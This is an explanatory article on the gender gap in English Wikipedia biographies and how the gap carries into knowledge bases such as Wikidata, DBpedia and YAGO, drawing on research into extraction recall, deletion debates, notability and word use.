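# Gender gaps in Wikipedia biographies and their passage into automatically built knowledge bases

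## How facts about people pass from Wikipedia into knowledge bases

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. About one in five biographies in its English edition is about a woman, and articles about women and men also differ in content. These differences can reach people who never open Wikipedia, because it is a main source for knowledge bases, which are databases of machine-readable facts that many researchers call knowledge graphs. Search engines use knowledge bases to answer queries directly. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a search for "dylan protest songs" that returns a list of songs. *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025), a study of how information professionals use one of these databases, also lists large language models among the technologies that draw on it.

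Two kinds of gap can pass from Wikipedia into a knowledge base. The biography gap is the difference between the number of articles or records about women and the number about men. The description gap is a difference in what those articles or records contain, for instance if articles about women name a spouse more often. A database with equal numbers of women and men would have no biography gap, but it could still list marriages mostly for the women and occupations mostly for the men.

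### From article to record

Marta Lindqvist, a Swedish engineer invented for this example, has an article in the English Wikipedia because she passed its notability test, which depends mainly on coverage in independent sources. Its infobox, the table of key facts at the top of many articles, lists her date of birth, birthplace, occupation and spouse. The body of the article adds that she married the architect Jonas Ek in 1958, designed a footbridge with him, and later taught at a technical college, a job for which the infobox has no row.

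A knowledge base stores this material as triples, each of which is one fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marta Lindqvist, spouse, Jonas Ek). An editor can type a triple in, a hand-written rule can copy it from the infobox, or a trained model can extract it from a sentence. The method matters because only a trained model can have learned from its examples to do better on men than on women.

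Most facts in Wikidata are typed in or copied. It opened in 2012 under the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that also hosts Wikipedia, and now has more than 100 million entries, or "items", according to *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). Lindqvist's item would have a number, and so would each relation, such as P569 for date of birth and P26 for spouse. An editor can add references to a triple, as well as qualifiers such as the dates on which a marriage began and ended. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) reproduces part of a real woman's record, which lists her as an instance of "human", her sex or gender as "female", and six occupations, from publicist to medical writer. A record like this doesn't include tone or emphasis, so a description gap that lies purely in wording stays in the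 article unless the wording affects which facts somebody enters.

The Wikidata community has been wary of importing facts without a human check. In 2014 Google offered it the contents of Freebase, an older knowledge base that the company was closing, which held 3 billion statements about 50 million entities. According to Weikum and colleagues, the community declined an automatic import and built a tool that let editors accept or reject statements one at a time. About 17 million statements were added to Wikidata.

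Bots make 52% of all edits to Wikidata, according to Koutsiana and colleagues. Farda-Sarbas (2024), in a dissertation, likewise describes a community that relies on bots for a majority of edits. A bot is a program that makes simple, repetitive edits, and its owner is supposed to get the community's approval before running it. Bots' share of edits is only a rough guide to their share of facts, because bots also edit names and descriptions. Koutsiana and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30% of bot edits concern names and descriptions, while almost 60% concern statements.

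Human editors also make many of their changes in bulk. According to *Wikidata* (2018), a paper on how people and bots work together on Wikidata, semi-automated tools account for around 60% of the edits by human editors, though fewer than 5% of those editors use them. One such tool, QuickStatements, accepts a file listing statements to add. A single editor with a spreadsheet of professional footballers, or of the members of a women's engineering society, could noticeably shift the database's gender balance without using a machine-learning model.

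Facts also pass from knowledge bases into Wikipedia. Zhang and Terveen show a Wikipedia infobox whose code fetches its contents from Wikidata. Lindqvist's spouse might therefore appear in her infobox because an editor entered the marriage in Wikidata, in which case the two would not be independent records of the same fact.

DBpedia, which began in 2007, uses rules to process infoboxes. In the early version, every distinct row label became a separate relation without manual checking, so two infobox designs with different labels for the same fact would have produced two relations. From 2009 the project mapped infobox designs by hand onto a cleaner set of relations, while keeping the raw rows. It also built a live version that followed Wikipedia's log of changes. Weikum and colleagues report that it could process up to 2.5 page updates a second when Wikipedia had 1.4, so a change to Lindqvist's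 infobox could reach DBpedia almost immediately. Her teaching post would still be missing, because the infobox has no row for it. For facts of this kind, DBpedia inherits the infoboxes' description gap, which may differ from that of the full articles.

YAGO, another early knowledge base, applied hand-written patterns to Wikipedia's categories and later to its infoboxes. One pattern would produce Lindqvist's year of birth from the category "1931 births" on her page. The first version turned every Wikipedia article into an entity, a design that carries the gender gap in biographies into the knowledge base almost unchanged.

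Hand-written rules can also change a gender gap. YAGO's makers preferred 5 million facts at 95% accuracy to 10 million at 80%, and accepted that they would miss many facts. When they rebuilt YAGO on top of Wikidata, they left out about 30 million entities for consistency, mostly little-known ones with very few facts. If women's records had fewer facts than men's on average, such a filter would lower women's share. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge bases, Kraft and Usbeck point out that people also choose which types and relations a database allows. A database with no "taught at" relation cannot record Lindqvist's teaching post.

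Much of Wikidata and DBpedia, then, does not come from learned models, which limits what we can conclude from testing one. If an extraction model misses more facts about women than about men, that is a reason to worry about databases built with it, but it does not explain why women are scarce in Wikidata. The articles, the editors, the bulk uploads and the outside world are all more obvious possible causes.

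### Facts from running text

To capture Lindqvist's teaching post, software has to analyse the sentence itself. It usually first finds the names, marking "Lindqvist" as a person and the college as an organisation. It then links each name to an entry in the knowledge base, which can be hard because names are ambiguous. In an example from Weikum and colleagues, "Jordan" may be a basketball player or a country. If Jonas Ek has no entry, the system should leave his name unlinked, and somebody has to create an entry for him before the database can record the marriage as a link between two people.

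The last step is relation extraction in the narrow sense. Given a sentence and two entities in it, a classifier either assigns them a relation from a fixed list, producing a triple of the two entities and their relation, or assigns none.

A fact that drops out at any step is missing from the result. The usual measure of this loss is recall, the share of the facts stated in the text that a system finds. The recall gap is the difference between a system's recall on facts about women and its recall on facts about men. Small gaps at each step add up. If each of the three steps keeps 98% of the men's facts that reach it and 97% of the women's, recall over the whole chain is 94.1% for men and 91.3% for women, a gap of nearly three points.

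*Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction* (Gaut, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two imaginary people, Beatrice and Ben. Wikipedia describes both as engineers, but a model that extracts facts from the articles outputs the occupation only for Ben. If this happened on a large scale, men would make up a larger share of the engineers in a knowledge base built from the output than they do in the articles. A program that used the knowledge base to answer questions would repeat the error.

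Whether a classifier behaves like this depends partly on its training examples, which can also come from the knowledge base. Early classifiers learned from sentences that people had labelled by hand, which is expensive. Two standard collections of the time held a total of 16,771 labelled relations. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, proposed a way to avoid hand labelling. Distant supervision makes training data by assuming that a sentence naming two entities expresses the relation that a knowledge base records between them.

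In Lindqvist's case the knowledge base contains (Marta Lindqvist, spouse, Jonas Ek). The method collects every sentence that names them both and labels each as an example of "spouse". The label is correct for the sentence about their wedding in 1958 but wrong for the one about the footbridge they designed. Mintz and colleagues expected such noise and relied on the volume of text to offset it. They pooled clues from all the sentences about a pair, such as the words between the two names and the grammatical path from one to the other, and trained a classifier to weight each clue. The classifier gives "married" a high weight for "spouse" because the word appears between the names of many recorded couples, unlike "designed a footbridge with".

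They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, covering 102 relations, and used 800,000 Wikipedia articles for training and 400,000 others for testing. The system extracted 10,000 facts, of which 67.6% were correct. Later systems replaced the hand-designed clues with neural networks, but many kept the labelling method. Gaut and colleagues used a variant of it with DBpedia as the knowledge base. They took sentences from the article about one member of a pair and required only that each sentence mention the other member. A sentence beginning "He and Michelle" in Barack Obama's article could therefore count as an example of "spouse".

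Much of Freebase came from tables in Wikipedia, including infoboxes. Mintz and colleagues saw this as an advantage because facts in those tables are likely to appear in Wikipedia's sentences too. It also makes the process circular, since facts from infoboxes enter the knowledge base, which is then used to label the sentences that train the classifier. If the new triples are added to the same knowledge base, the classifier's output becomes a source of its own training data.

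A gap could get into the classifier this way because a woman with no record supplies no labelled sentences, so a database consisting mostly of men yields examples mostly about men. Omitted facts can also do harm. A classifier needs examples of "no relation", and Mintz and colleagues made theirs from a random 1% of the pairs that appear in no Freebase relation. They acknowledged that some of these pairs would actually be related, but expected the effect to be small on average. Even if it is, it could differ between groups. If a database left out women's marriages more often than men's, sentences about women's marriages would more often go into training as examples of "no relation".

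The clues can be gendered. Among the heavily weighted clues for the relation "parents", Mintz and colleagues list the words "son of" between two personal names. Their clues had to match exactly, so "daughter of" could get a weight only from sentences about daughters, and a text that mentions fewer women has fewer of those sentences. Hundreds of thousands of articles may well have contained enough of them. The paper does not break down its results by gender, so this is only a possible mechanism.

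The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, was designed to learn from its own output. It began with a hand-made list of about 300 types and 500 relations, with a few dozen examples of each. It extracted candidate facts from web pages, accepted those with high confidence as beliefs, and retrained its extractors on those beliefs. People occasionally corrected errors. Weikum and colleagues note that NELL learned prominent cases fast and had more trouble with rarely mentioned ones. If web pages mentioned women less often, this kind of retraining could make the shortage of facts about them worse with each round. NELL and Wikidata are built in nearly opposite ways, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

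### Measuring what happens to a gap

A system inherits a gap if the gap in its output equals the gap in the text it processed. It amplifies the gap if the output gap is larger and dampens it if the output gap is smaller.

For the biography gap, a short formula gives the result. Let p be women's share of the source, r_f the system's recall for women and r_m its recall for men. Of all the facts in the source, the system finds a fraction p·r_f that are about women and a fraction (1 − p)·r_m that are about men. Women's share of the output is therefore:

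p·r_f / (p·r_f + (1 − p)·r_m)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a source covers 200 women and 800 men, with one fact about each, and that a system has a recall of 90% for women and 94% for men. It finds 180 facts about women and 752 about men. Women's share falls from 20% in the source to 19.3% in the output (180 of 932), so the system slightly amplifies the gap.

Women's share of the output depends only on the ratio of the two recalls. A system that found half of the women's facts and half of the men's would output 100 and 400, and women's share would stay at 20%. A large change in that share requires a large gap in recall. With men's recall still at 94%, women's recall would have to fall to about 66% to lower the share from 20% to 15%. When four in five people in a source are men, most of the imbalance in the output will usually come from the source.

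Shares are a better guide than raw differences in this comparison. The invented source has 600 more men than women, and the output has 572 more. The difference shrinks only because the system missed some facts about both men and women, so it isn't an improvement.

The formula treats p as women's share of the facts, which equals their share of the articles only if articles about women and men state the same number of facts on average. It also leaves out false triples. At the precision that Mintz and colleagues reported, about a third of the output was wrong, and such errors would also change women's share if they were more common for one gender than the other.

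The same kind of failure can instead narrow the description gap. Suppose that 40% of women's articles and 20% of men's mention a spouse, a ratio of 2.0. A system with a recall of 85% on the women's marriages and 90% on the men's outputs a spouse for 34% of the women and 18% of the men, so the ratio falls to 1.89. As in the earlier example, the system did worse on women, but here it dampened the gap because women's articles mentioned a spouse more often to begin with. Dampening is not necessarily an improvement, since the women's records in this example are less complete than the men's.

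A recall gap can also have more than one cause. The model may have been trained on too few examples about women, or sentences about women may be harder to classify because people write them differently. Gaut and colleagues caution that the performance differences they found do not necessarily mean that the model itself is biased.

Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of the facts stated in Wikipedia's sentences. Researchers either have people check a sample of sentences or use an existing knowledge base as the answer key. Using a knowledge base takes less work, but it is incomplete. Mintz and colleagues held back half of their Freebase facts to use as a key, and noted that this test counts some correct answers as errors because Freebase lacks those facts. If a key is missing more facts about women than about men, comparisons between them will be unreliable too.

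Zhang and Terveen ask whether Wikidata reflects an existing gender imbalance or adds to it. They compare it with United States employment statistics and, for five academic professions, with lists of prize-winners. Comparing a knowledge base with the world in this way is sensible for studying what editors choose to include, but it cannot detect whether software lost anything from a text. If women make up 35% of a profession and 20% of the articles about its members, software with perfect recall will produce a knowledge base in which 20% of those members are women. The shortfall from 35% comes entirely from the articles.

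The two tests can even give opposite results. If the women and men in the spouse example were equally likely to be married, the true ratio would be 1.0. The output's ratio of 1.89 would then be closer to the truth than the articles' ratio, because the output omits more of the women's marriages.

Kraft and Usbeck describe what linguists call reporting bias, in which people tend to mention what seems unusual and leave out what seems obvious, so how often a fact appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is in life. They also doubt that it is enough for a database to match the world. A database that contains only male presidents of the United States is accurate, but a program that draws statistical inferences from it would predict that only men can or will hold the office.

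## Who gets a Wikipedia biography

On 20 June 2026, the English Wikipedia had 2,135,812 biographies, of which 435,186 (20.38%) were about women. The count comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write articles about women and track the totals. The name refers to Wikipedia's red links, which lead to pages nobody has written yet.

Women's share of biographies was 15.53% in October 2014 and passed 20% in December 2024. It rose by about a quarter of a percentage point in 2025, less than half the rise in 2017. Women have made up between 24% and 30% of net additions every year since 2016, so the slowdown is mostly due to editors adding fewer biographies to a larger total. They added about 64,000 in 2025, compared with 105,000 in 2019. If the 2025 additions were repeated every year, women's share would take about 47 years to reach 25% and could never pass 28.3%.

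The early part of this series is less reliable. The project took its totals from a counting tool called Humaniki, and until 2017 those totals were lower than a research paper's count from 2014. Some of the apparent growth before 2017 may therefore come from the tool including existing biographies it had previously missed.

Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025) found in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* that women were the subjects of 6.98% of the biographies created in 2001 and 23.24% of those created in 2022. Women in Red's figure for 2022 is 30%. The two sources differ in coverage because Yunus and colleagues gathered people from DBpedia one occupational class at a time and ended up with roughly 740,000, well under half of the total number of biographies. Both sources show a rise, but the level in a given year depends on which people the data include.

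Other language editions have gaps of a similar size. Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016), in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, counted biographies in the 20 largest editions using data from 2014. Women's share was lowest in German, at 13.2%, and highest in Korean, at 22.6%, with English at 15.5%. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, cite later figures of 17% to 23% for seven large editions, including French, Arabic and German. The editions overlap heavily, however. Wagner and colleagues found that, on average, 97% of the people in an edition also had an article in English, so the similar gaps are only weak evidence that the habits of any one community of editors matter little.

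### The past and the professions

Part of the gap comes from history. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, women are 11.9% of the people born before 1907, 15.3% of those born later who have died, and 24.9% of the living. They cite an estimate of 5% to 10% for people born in the 17th and 18th centuries. Editors today can do little to close the gap where nobody recorded what women did.

History explains only part of the gap, however. Among living people, who make up 56% of the biographies in the same data, women's share is 24.9%, compared with 19.8% overall.

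Among the living, much of the gap comes from sport. Andrew Gray, a Wikipedia editor, worked out women's share of living people with biographies in 2023, with and without athletes. Women in Red reproduces the results:

| Decade of birth | Women's share, everyone | Women's share, without athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
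| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| 2000s | 25.1% | 54.0% |

About 85% of the living people born in the 1990s with a Wikipedia article were athletes, and about 20% of those athletes were women. The remaining 23,000 people were evenly split between women and men.

People who are famous before 35 and do not play sport are probably performers more often than they are judges or professors. The balance for the 1990s cohort could shift as its members reach the age at which people become judges, so the last column is not a forecast. The figures also don't show whether the sports articles amount to a bias. Professional sport is mostly male, but editors also chose to cover it in far more depth than other occupations. Yunus and colleagues found men in the majority in every occupational class except beauty queens, models and Playboy playmates.

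### Sources and editors

Wikipedia's notability test depends on coverage in independent sources. If journalists and scholars had written less about women than about men, even an editor who applied the test fairly would write fewer articles about women.

There is some evidence of such a gap in academic journals. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* covers 190,350 journal articles about individual people from 1945 to 2014. Women's share of the subjects rose slowly until the 1970s and then stayed at around 20%. It was almost 24% in the arts and humanities and just over 12% in technology and in the physical sciences. The similarity to Wikipedia's 20% is probably a coincidence, because so many Wikipedia biographies are about athletes. But an editor looking for published material on physicists would find less about women.

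Men also write most of Wikipedia. A large opt-in survey in 2008 suggested that more than 80% of editors were male, and in 2019 the head of the Wikimedia Foundation said women made up 15% to 20% of contributors. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, describes two ways this could affect the articles. Established editors may put women off joining, and they may define and enforce the criteria for new articles in ways that count against women. Both are plausible, but a mostly male group of editors and a mostly male set of biographies could each result from the same wider inequalities, so finding them together does not show that one causes the other. Deletion debates are better evidence because they show editors judging whether particular people should have articles.

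### Deletion debates

Any editor can nominate an article for deletion. Others then argue for about a week, usually over notability, and an administrator closes the debate. The article may be kept, deleted, merged into another article, or turned into a redirect that sends readers to another article.

In *Ms. Categorized*, the sociologist Tripodi examined the debates over 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. She reports that editors were more likely to nominate biographies of women than of men, but that debates about women were also more likely to end with the article being kept. She concludes that editors often wrongly judge women to be non-notable.

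Tripodi's data did not show how soon after its creation each article was nominated for deletion. Huq and Ciampaglia followed almost two million biographies from the day of their creation up to November 2023. They used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can include articles nobody had nominated by the end of the study, to compare nomination rates among articles still at risk of nomination. After allowing for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical, and for how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared, they found that the rate was 26% higher for women. Editors were much slower to nominate historical figures, but this difference was smaller for women than for men.

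Women were the subjects of 19.8% of all biographies but 25.5% of those nominated for deletion. Editors deleted a smaller share of the nominated biographies of women (45.9%) than of men (52.4%), and the debates that ended in deletion took longer when the subject was a woman.

One would expect this pattern if editors were too quick to doubt women's notability and the debates then corrected some of the mistakes. But the analysis did not control for article length, references or the subject's profession. Articles from recent campaigns may have been shorter and less well sourced when they were nominated. The outcomes are also an imperfect measure of notability, because some articles have organised defenders. Women in Red keeps a public list of articles about women that are up for deletion, and *Ms. Categorized*, a summary by Tripodi's research centre, CITAP, describes volunteers spending extra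 time rebutting nominations.

In *"Too Soon" to Count*, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi tried to hold notability constant. They looked at debates in which editors argued that it was "too soon" for an article about an academic, meaning that the person did not yet have enough independent coverage. According to Huq and Ciampaglia, women of any race with a strong presence in search engines were more likely to lose their articles on these grounds, but men with a similar presence were not. Search results are a rough measure of notability, since a person can have many hits without a single source that Wikipedia would accept.

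Deletion has very little direct effect on the overall count. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, taking out every biography that editors deleted, merged or redirected after a debate lowers women's share from 19.79% to 19.70%. The data leave out people without a Wikidata record, articles that editors removed through quicker procedures, and people whose articles never appeared. Donna Strickland had no article when she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, because editors had rejected a draft about her as not notable enough. Both of her co-winners had been in Wikipedia since 2005. The fear of deletion may also discourage people from writing about women. Even so, the gap in these data is about 1.2 million articles, so only a very large number of such cases could explain much of it.

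Mergers are rare, but they affect women and men differently. Of the women's biographies that editors merged or redirected, about 20% went to an article about a man, while less than 2% of the men's went to an article about a woman. Huq and Ciampaglia shuffled the destinations at random 1,000 times and found that the larger number of men's articles could not explain the difference. They suggest that editors tend to see these women as the partners or relatives of notable men.

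When a woman's biography is merged into her husband's article as a paragraph, she loses her own infobox and categories, which DBpedia and YAGO draw on. Her Wikidata record can remain after the article is gone. Huq and Ciampaglia used such records to work out which deleted pages had been biographies.

### The glass ceiling argument

The deletion figures cover articles that somebody challenged. Wagner and colleagues asked more generally whether women need to be more notable than men to get into Wikipedia. They reasoned that if editors held women to a higher standard, fewer women would get in, but those who did would be more notable on average than the men. They expected this effect to be strongest among people of modest fame, whom they called "local heroes", because no editor would seriously dispute an article about a worldwide celebrity.

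They measured notability in two ways. First, they compared how many language editions had articles about women and men, controlling for profession and decade of birth. Second, they measured interest on Google for a random sample of about 5,000 people born between 1900 and 2000. For each person, they counted the number of countries and the number of months in which searches for the person's name passed a threshold set by Google.

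Women with articles were slightly more notable on average, and the gap in numbers was wider among local heroes than among people who had articles in almost every language. Wagner and colleagues interpreted this as a subtle glass ceiling, but said they could not tell whether it came from editors or their sources. Editors might apply different standards to women and men without realising it, or they might apply the same standard to books and newspapers that cover only exceptional women.

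A further difficulty is that the average notability of people with articles depends on how far above the bar they are, as well as on the bar itself, so a higher average for women does not by itself show that they faced a higher bar. Suppose that anyone with a notability score of at least 5 gets an article. Of 100 men who qualify, 80 have a score of 6 and 20 have a score of 10, for an average of 6.8. Of 20 women who qualify, 12 have a score of 6 and 8 have a score of 10, for an average of 7.6. The women are more notable on average although everyone faced the same bar. Something like this could happen if there were many barely notable men, for instance in the lower divisions of professional football. Controlling for profession removes some of the problem but probably not all of it.

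Krivaa and Coscia (2024), in *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia*, built a network from the links between 9,540 biographies of people born between 1750 and 1950 who had articles in several languages. They estimated the strength of each link from the article's text, then removed links step by step, starting with those most likely to be noise. Women tended to have the statistically stronger links. Krivaa and Coscia infer that a woman gets an article only if she has more significant connections to other people in the encyclopedia.

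This provides some independent support, since it uses neither search data nor a count of languages. But it relies on the assumption that, without a higher bar, women's and men's links would be equally strong. If editors write differently about women's connections to other people, that alone could make the links differ. Like Wagner and colleagues, Krivaa and Coscia had data only on people who already had articles.

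### Counting the people without articles

A better test starts from a full list of people who might have an article and checks which of them do. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar did this in 2026 for biology professors at 146 research universities in the United States. According to *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026), they searched the English Wikipedia by hand for 2,104 women and 3,721 men who held posts in 2024. They found articles for 197 women (9.36%) and 278 men (7.47%), so women were 25% more likely to have one.

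This group still has a biography gap, because more men than women have articles. But women are 36% of the professors and 41% of those with articles, so the gender imbalance is smaller among professors with articles than in the profession as a whole.

The overall figure understates the difference between women and men at the same career stage. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026), women are 47% of the assistant professors but only 30% of the full professors, who have nearly all the articles. Among full professors, 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men had an article, so women were about 53% more likely to have one. Among assistant professors, there was almost no difference.

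The men with articles had more publications and citations on average than the women with articles. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar take this as a sign that men now need a stronger research record to get an article. This is the glass ceiling argument in reverse, with the same weakness. Women in these departments have fewer publications and citations on average, so the women with articles could well have lower averages even if men and women had to meet the same standard.

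Their comparison of people with similar records is more convincing. They sorted the professors into 13 groups by h-index, a measure of output and influence (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Women and men in the lowest groups were equally likely to have a Wikipedia article, but women were significantly more likely to have one in nine groups with higher scores.

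A survey of professors in Germany suggests, though, that a publication record may be a poor substitute for notability in Wikipedia's sense. Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf (2026) looked at which of 1,839 professors had an article in the German Wikipedia. In *Women in blue*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, Bayer and Czarking0 report that neither the number of published articles nor the number of awards predicted having one. Press coverage did, but only slightly. Professors who networked more or were more active on social media were more likely to have an article, and those at universities of applied sciences were much less likely to. If women biologists get more press attention than men with the same h-index, editors could favour them in practice without holding them to a lower standard.

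Spagert and colleagues also found an advantage for women, whose odds of having an article were about 40% higher than men's with the other factors held equal. They found this difference only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The data come from an online survey, and the professors who answered it may be more interested in publicity than those who did not. The study also covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether women in Germany were previously at a disadvantage.

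The slight advantage for women professors in some sciences today is compatible with the higher bar for women that Wagner and colleagues found in data from 2014. In the biology census, men were significantly better covered until 2018, and women moved significantly ahead only in 2022. Dolan adds that earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found men roughly twice as likely as women to have an article. The census gives a somewhat uncertain picture of the past because it includes only people who still had a post in 2024. It would be wrong to extend the new result to politicians or footballers, whom neither study covers.

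### What the editing campaigns changed

Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded Women in Red in July 2015. Its members compile lists of women without Wikipedia articles. They also hold edit-a-thons, events where people write the missing articles together.

For the biology professors, we can estimate how much this contributed. Of the 197 women's biographies, 163 date from 2015 or later. According to figures quoted by Bayer and Czarking0, editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163, and students on university courses created 13. A separate project on women scientists accounts for 16, but 14 of those came from people who also belonged to Women in Red. Without the 78 articles, 5.7% of the women would have a biography, compared with 7.5% of the men. The project's members therefore wrote enough articles to account for the entire reversal. This is an upper limit on the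 project's effect, because other editors would presumably have written some of the articles eventually.

The project's effect on Wikipedia as a whole is much harder to estimate. Its page gives a total of 255,624 articles for 2015 to 2025, but this total isn't limited to its members' work. A program compiles the monthly lists from new biographies whose subjects Wikidata records as female, regardless of who wrote them. The total is larger than the net increase in women's biographies over almost the same period, which was 221,190.

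Other evidence suggests that campaigns make a difference. Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón compared articles connected with edit-a-thons to 8,000 biographies that were not. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, the events produced new articles about women and increased views. Krivaa and Coscia looked at pages created in March, when many editors make a point of adding women, and found that the difference in the strength of links between women and men was smaller but still present.

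Campaigns' choice of subjects probably explains some of the unevenness in the results. A volunteer who wants to write about women in science can find a list of professors and work through it. If most campaigns focus on scientists and artists, coverage of women could overtake coverage of men in those fields while the overall gap barely changes, because so many articles are about male athletes.

### What share to expect

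How far 20% falls short depends on what the share should be. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, argues that 50% is the wrong target for an encyclopedia of notable people, because women did not have equal chances to become notable. Koren instead starts from five lists of the most important topics, which Wikipedia's editors maintain. In the two shortest lists, women are 8.2% of 110 people and 5.4% of 203. Their share is around 10% in two longer lists, with about 1,900 people each, and 16.8% in the longest, with 14,645 people.

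Women's share thus tends to rise as the criteria become looser, and it would reach about half if all 117 billion people who have ever lived were included. Koren estimated the shares in between by judgement and got a little over 25% for an encyclopedia with two million biographies. The result does not depend much on the exact curve. A straight line from the longest list to all of humanity, with the number of people on a logarithmic scale, gives about 27%.

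The estimate depends on the lists, which Wikipedia's own editors compiled, and Koren admits that the exercise is "all rather pseudo-scientific". If those editors undervalue women, they will have done so in the lists too, and the estimate will be too low. Koren considers the lists careful enough to trust, which is close to assuming that the editors don't undervalue women.

Koren's pattern also seems to conflict with the one Wagner and colleagues found. In the lists, women's share is lowest among the most important people. In the 2014 data, the gap was smaller among people with articles in almost every language than among local heroes. The lists and the language counts most likely measure different things, since a living singer can have articles in dozens of languages without coming close to a list of the most important people in history. "More notable" therefore has no single meaning in this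 debate, and a finding about the bar for women may depend on which meaning a researcher chooses.

The number of missing articles depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If editors added only biographies of women, they would need about 132,000 to bring women's share to 25% and nearly 1.3 million to bring it to 50%. A census such as the one of biology professors involves less guesswork, because it identifies the people who could have had an article. But it takes the make-up of the profession as given. If universities had promoted more women to full professor, the baseline would be higher.

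## How articles about women and men differ

Much of the research on the description gap appeared around 2015 and describes Wikipedia as it was in 2014. Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015), in *First Women, Second Sex*, analysed 893,380 biographies in the English edition, of which 15.5% were about women. They took each person's gender from an earlier dataset that inferred it by counting words such as "he" and "her". In a random sample of 500 biographies, that method assigned no one the wrong gender and missed 2.4% of people.

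### Words and topics

Graells-Garrido and colleagues first looked at lead sections, the summaries at the top of articles. For each word or two-word phrase, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each gender:

PMI(word, gender) = log [P(word, gender) / (P(word) × P(gender))]

A word's score for a gender is zero if the word is as common in articles about that gender as in biographies generally, and positive if it is more common. Words with high scores for women included "actress", which appeared in 15.9% of women's lead sections, "female" (5.6%), "her husband" (4.1%) and "first woman" (1.9%). For men they included "played" (14.2%), "league" (5.9%) and "football" (4.5%).

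Graells-Garrido and colleagues also compared how often words from 20 categories in a psychological dictionary, such as family, health and work, appeared in articles about women and men. Only two categories differed significantly. Words about sexuality were more common for women and words about thinking were more common for men, which the researchers connect to the idea that writers treat women as objects. The finding about thinking is weak because it only just reached significance, 20 tests would produce about one false positive by chance, and the most frequent "thinking" words were "became" and "known".

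Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, studied the English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Russian editions. Their largest list of notable people had about 109,000 articles, 12,685 of them about women. They trained a simple classifier to guess a person's gender from the words in the article, and native speakers sorted the 150 words most useful to the classifier in each language into categories. Between 23% and 32% of the words that pointed to a woman concerned family, relationships or gender, compared with at most 4% of those that pointed to a man.

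In English, "husband" was 9.2 times as common in women's articles as in men's. This ratio is hard to interpret because a man's article would normally mention a wife instead, so words that fit both genders are better evidence. "Divorced" and related words were 4.4 times as common in women's articles, "marriage" 3.8 times and "child" 3.0 times. The ratio for divorce was between 4.2 and 4.8 in all six languages.

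About 37% of the English articles that mention divorce would be about women, given the actual numbers of women and men on the list. The paper's claim that such an article is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man would be true only if the list had equal numbers of women and men.

The following year, Wagner and colleagues split the English biographies by whether the person was born before 1900. They took the 200 words and phrases with the highest PMI for each gender and counted those about family, gender or relationships. For people born before 1900, there were 30 for women and 4 for men. For people born later, there were 19 and 6, a difference they reported as not statistically significant.

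The second result seems to come from an error in the test. The published statistic matches the result of treating the percentages as counts out of 100 words, although there were 200 words per gender. An ordinary chi-square test on the actual counts gives a p-value of about 0.03 instead of the reported 0.14, though some categories contain too few words for either p-value to be very reliable. The gap was smaller for people born after 1900, but the data do not show that it had disappeared.

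### Abstract and concrete language

Psychologists have found that people tend to describe their own group's successes in abstract terms and its failures in concrete ones, and do the reverse for outsiders. Calling an architect "brilliant" is abstract because the adjective generalises about the person, while saying that the architect won a prize is concrete because it reports one event. Since most Wikipedia editors are men, Wagner and colleagues (2016) looked for the same pattern in lead sections. They used a list of positive and negative words and measured what share of each were adjectives.

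Adjectives made up 27.96% of the positive words about men and 25.53% of those about women. For negative words, the shares were 13.47% for men and 13.69% for women. Both differences are in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but the second is tiny. Both persisted among the roughly 50,000 biographies with longer lead sections after the researchers controlled for profession and century of birth.

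Wagner and colleagues attribute this difference to editors, who are supposed to write in their own words. But an editor who paraphrases a newspaper closely could keep its adjectives, so the difference may come partly from the sources. It would affect a knowledge base only if editors used adjectives in place of statements about events, which the study did not test.

### Infobox fields

Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared how often each of the 340 fields in DBpedia's copy of the infoboxes appeared for women and men. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, gives women's share of the biographies with each field.

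| Infobox field | Men with the field | Women with the field | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1.56% | 6.86% | 45% |
| Birth name | 4.01% | 11.46% | 34% |
| Title | 9.17% | 19.65% | 28% |
| Occupation | 12.52% | 23.28% | 25% |
| Team | 14.06% | 1.97% | 3% |
| Position | 13.62% | 1.68% | 2% |

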